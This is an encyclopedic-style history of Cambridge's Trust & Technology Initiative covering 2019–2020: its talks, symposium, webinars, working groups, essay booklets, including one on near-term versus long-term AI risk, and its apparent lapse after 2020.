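| 19 February 2019 | Diane Coyle | Bennett Institute for Public Policy |
| 5 March 2019 | Amanda Prorok | Computer Science and Technology |
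| 7 May 2019 | Amanda Brock | Trustable |
| 10 October 2019 | Ella McPherson | Sociology |

According to Meetup's *Trust and Technology Initiative, lunchtime talk* (2019), Coyle's subject was competition and regulation in the digital sector, and Prorok planned to speak about coordinating groups of robots and vehicles on the road. The topics of the other five are uncertain. The list omits the 2019 symposium and a 2020 webinar that the same site includes among the Initiative's events, so a gap between dates is weak evidence that nothing happened.

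The organisers planned the symposium for 19 September 2019, almost exactly a year after the launch. Talks.cam's *Trust & Technology Initiative 2019 Symposium* (2019) lists it at Churchill College from 2pm to 8pm, including a drinks reception. The listing still shows "Speaker to be confirmed", but ORG Cambridge, the local branch of the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, passed on a list of seven confirmed speakers in its *Cambridge University Trust & Technology Initiative 2019 Symposium* (2019).

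Four of the seven speakers sat on the Initiative's committees: McPherson, Jennifer Gabrys, David Erdos and Jess Whittlestone. The others were Beth Singler, a research fellow in artificial intelligence who had also spoken at the launch; Catherine Rhodes, executive director of CSER; and Ian Manning, a county councillor and the only one from outside the University. None held a post in computer science or engineering. The early list focused much more on society and policy than the launch programme had, though the organisers may have added technical speakers later.

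No programme for the event or report of it has been found. It probably went ahead, since the Initiative later wrote that its essays came partly from "annual symposia".

### Webinars in 2020

In June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Initiative and Cambridge Judge Business School launched a series of webinars called "The digital (dis)comfort zone". Andrea Lorenz, then the coordinator, announced two webinars a month throughout the summer. At each one, two speakers would give informal 15-minute talks before the audience asked questions and met in small online groups. Lorenz (2020) suggested bringing a drink to this "digital happy hour". Three local business networks supported the series.

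One of them advertised a session on self-driving cars in Cambridge Wireless' *Coming to a Road near You*. Prorok was to explain how engineers can train vehicles to drive safely among obstacles and human-driven cars. Ellie Wooldridge, of the Connected Places Catapult, a British centre for transport and urban innovation, was to present studies comparing how passengers come to trust automated and human drivers. The pairing suited a network that wanted engineers to hear from people who study users. The organisers chose not to record the webinars, perhaps to encourage open conversation, so it is hard to tell how the discussions went or how many of the planned sessions took place.

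In October the Initiative announced an "International Webinar Month" for November, with talks on AI, machine learning and data science. Only one talk is known in any detail. On 12 November Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was to speak about how AI systems acquire biases and what developers and users can do about them. The abstract in Talks.cam's *How Could a Robot be Racist* (2020) mentions tools to reduce "our overtrust in these AI technologies", a topic close to the Initiative's original interest in misplaced trust. C2D3's *How Could a Robot be Racist* (2020), a notice from Cambridge's centre for data-driven research, names the Initiative as the organiser. The talk is the last dated event the Initiative is known to have organised.

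### The reading group and the disinformation group

Jennifer Cobbe and Christopher Markou convened a reading group called Critical Perspectives on Law, Technology, & Society, which attracted people from law, computer science, sociology and economics. Lily Hands, a doctoral student in law, described the group in the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 collection.

One of the first sessions was on *Understanding Media* by Marshall McLuhan, who argued that a medium shapes human relations whatever content it carries. Hands used the idea in her first-year doctoral report to consider what might happen to law, a system based on justice, if its medium changed from ordinary language to binary code. The group also often discussed the economic system behind new technology. Hands came to think that law not only responds to inventions but also helps determine, through rules on property and contract,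 which ones appear and who profits from them.

Hands credited the group with "several breakthroughs" in her work. This is one person's account, in a publication by the organisers, but it is unusually specific, and few other sources show the Initiative changing what a researcher did.

There is more evidence of practical work by the Disinformation and Media Literacy group. Its co-convener Rory Finnin defined disinformation as a deliberate attempt to both deceive and gratify. People share it partly because it entertains them or gives them a sense of belonging, so correcting the facts is not enough. The group therefore promoted cultural events and free online games in which players learn to recognise the tricks of disinformation by encountering them in a harmless form. Researchers call this "inoculation" or "pre-bunking". Members also helped translate the games and other tools into languages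 including Arabic and Ukrainian, and wanted older people as well as schoolchildren to learn media literacy.

Finnin wrote that research by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden had shown that such games work. In February 2020 the two won a $10,000 research prize from the University of Florida for a paper the judges picked from 74 entries. The Trust & Technology Initiative called them "SRI members" on its news page. They deserve the credit for the research, and the Initiative's part in it is unclear. In November the Initiative released a recording of a discussion between Cambridge academics and DROG, a Dutch team that works against disinformation.

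### The booklets and the Covid-19 essays

The Initiative published a booklet of essays in each of its three years. The last, *Digital Future(s)*, has eleven contributions, several of which describe research their authors were already doing elsewhere. The Initiative brought these contributions readers from other disciplines, but it probably didn't fund the research or come up with the idea for it.

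Hutchings's essay is a good example. Criminals who trade online cannot complain to the police if a partner cheats them, so they depend on reputation, and newcomers have none. Hutchings and her colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre studied 190,000 contracts from an online criminal market over two years to find out how newcomers get started. Most newcomers began with small currency exchanges, often between Bitcoin and PayPal, and took on larger ones as others came to trust them. The pandemic brought the market more business but did not transform it.

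Two other projects were at an earlier stage. Phillip Stanley-Marbell, an engineer, wrote that computers usually treat sensor readings as exact, so a self-driving car may make billions of calculations from a wrong measurement. He was designing hardware and software that track the uncertainty. Gabrys set out plans for a pilot study with Sciences Po in Paris on people who collect their own environmental data.

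Jennifer Daffron, of the Centre for Risk Studies, argued that Covid-19 had seriously reduced trust in digital systems, whereas WannaCry, a computer virus that cost the National Health Service £92 million in 2017, had not. People suddenly had to rely on hurried arrangements for working and shopping at home. Online sales rose from 7% to 13% of British grocery sales in about eight weeks, and scams increased by 400% in March 2020. These figures are good evidence of greater dependence and danger, but they do not measure trust. The one study of trust she cited was about the mainstream media. Her larger claim may be right, but it needed surveys of what people thought of the systems they were using.

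The Initiative also put together a separate set of 16 essays on Covid-19, trust and technology. The titles on the Initiative's website cover topics including misinformation, data protection law, digital currencies and travel. At least two are about contact-tracing apps, which governments were developing to warn people who had been near an infected person.

### The essay on near-term and long-term AI

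Whittlestone and Shahar Avin's contribution to the 2020 collection deals most directly with AI risk. They described a research community that had split into two clusters. The "near-term" cluster studied the effects of AI systems already in use or about to be, and the "long-term" cluster studied the possibility that human-level AI could threaten humanity's existence. They thought both kinds of work were worthwhile but had limits.

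Near-term research tends to react to problems after they have become public. Whittlestone and Avin's examples were racial bias in software for parole decisions, and breaches in the sharing of patient data between DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in London. (In the same collection, Julian Huppert, who had chaired DeepMind Health's panel of reviewers, wrote that investigators had attributed the serious failings to the hospital.) As AI becomes part of more important systems, mistakes will do more damage and be harder to correct. Long-term research rests on assumptions so broad that it is hard to know what it implies for decisions today.

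Whittlestone and Avin therefore wanted more work on the 5 to 15 years ahead, and gave examples of what could go wrong in that period:

- language models could run fake online personas and damage public debate
- machine learning in critical infrastructure could cause accidents that kill many people
- bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in extreme inequality
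- frequent changes in many sectors could strain international treaties

They recommended looking for measures that would help in many possible futures, instead of concentrating on scenarios in which human-level AI arrives suddenly. They also wanted researchers and the public to develop shared visions of a good future with AI, which would require both technical experts, who know what systems might soon do, and people from many other backgrounds. They thought existing methods of exploring the future usually provided either deep expertise or wide participation, and that none was well suited to combining the two.

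The essay makes a strong case for the middle period but does not describe how such an exercise would run. Its argument also works best if human-level AI is more than 15 years away. If it came sooner, the most extreme risks would fall inside the middle period, and researchers could not treat them as a separate, more abstract subject. Whittlestone and Avin wanted the field as a whole to cover the gap, but did not ask every group to change its focus.

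### Work by others on the news page

The Trust & Technology Initiative also shared announcements from elsewhere on its news page. In April 2020 it publicised a report by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and other organisations on ten ways to make claims about AI development verifiable, so that outsiders can check whether a developer is acting responsibly. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the Initiative commissioned the report. The same month it reported an appeal by more than 300 academics for privacy in contact-tracing apps. In December it advertised a new master's degree in AI ethics that CFI was helping to launch.

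The Data Trusts Initiative was separate from the Trust and Technology Initiative, despite its similar name and shared host department. It was a joint project with the University of Birmingham and had its own funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. "Trust" here means a legal arrangement. People already have rights over their personal data, but using them takes knowledge and time. In a data trust, according to the Trust & Technology Initiative's *The Data Trusts Initiative*, they pool those rights and trustees make decisions on their behalf. ML@CL, a Cambridge machine learning group, adds that the trustee should be independent and manage the pool for the members' benefit. Members still have to trust the trustee in the ordinary sense.

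### How the Initiative ended

The newest item on the news page, dated 21 December 2020, is a call for research proposals to the Data Trusts Initiative. *Digital Future(s)* must date from about the same time. Simon Moore's essay in it mentions Apple's M1 computers, announced on 10 November 2020, and Stanley-Marbell's essay refers to work due to appear in January 2021.

In that booklet, the Trust & Technology Initiative headed its committee lists "SRI 2018-2020" and wrote that Lorenz "served" as coordinator in 2020. Both details suggest that the organisers knew a period was ending. But they did not announce a closure, and they hoped to start "new conversations beyond the 2020 horizon" and invited researchers to join, host events and help set the agenda. Several biographical notes still have "page X" in place of a page number, so the editors may have finished in a hurry.

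The dates fit a single three-year term. The Initiative was an SRI by February 2018, so a first term would have ended by early 2021. By September 2024 the University of Cambridge listed four SRIs and three Strategic Research Networks, and the Initiative was not among them. It was also missing from the University's 2026 list of SRIs and its June 2026 list of IRCs. The Initiative therefore very likely lost its formal status, although the lists do not show exactly when.

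Two other web pages describe the Initiative as if it were still active, but neither includes any activity after 2020. In November 2025 its home page still described a working forum, and in August 2026 CSaP still stated that the Initiative "brings together and drives forward" research. Organisations often leave old pages online, so these descriptions may be out of date.

Talks.cam has a list called *Trust & Technology Initiative* that contains no talks. Its contact is Yael Konforti, who is not in any of the committee lists. The page has no date, but if the site numbers its lists in order, this one was created after the list for Howard's webinar in November 2020. Someone may therefore have planned more events for 2021 that either never took place or were advertised elsewhere.

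Neither the Initiative nor the University appears to have announced a closure or given a reason for one. It is unclear whether the co-chairs applied for a second term.

The SRI on reproduction lasted longer than the Initiative. The University had planned for it to start in 2018–19, and it was still an SRI in September 2024, about six years later. By June 2026 it had become an IRC, which was the route the University had intended for successful SRIs. The Initiative did not follow that route. This difference is weak evidence of the quality of either, because the University's reviews of the two do not seem to be public.

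The University has since made its funding for SRIs more generous. Its 2026 call offered new SRIs £65,000 a year for five years, and possibly for three more. The first term is two years longer than under the 2020 call, and its total funding has nearly doubled to £325,000, not adjusted for inflation. The longer term may matter more than the extra money, because it gives a group time to build partnerships and apply for outside grants before its core funding runs out. With a five-year term, the Initiative would have had support until about 2023.

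### Related work at Cambridge now

Several Cambridge bodies now study similar questions, though no known source calls any of them the Initiative's successor. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which the Initiative listed in its online research directory, is probably the closest to Laura James's concerns about corporate power. Its executive director, Gina Neff, studies how digital technology affects workers, workplaces and everyday life, according to SXSW London's *Gina Neff*.

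The Institute for Technology and Humanity brings together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, so it covers both the present effects of AI and its extreme risks. The University's ai@cam programme aims to develop AI that serves "science, citizens, and society". Its director, Jessica Montgomery, also leads the Data Trusts Initiative, which the Bennett School's page *Jessica Montgomery* describes as an incubator for pilot projects.
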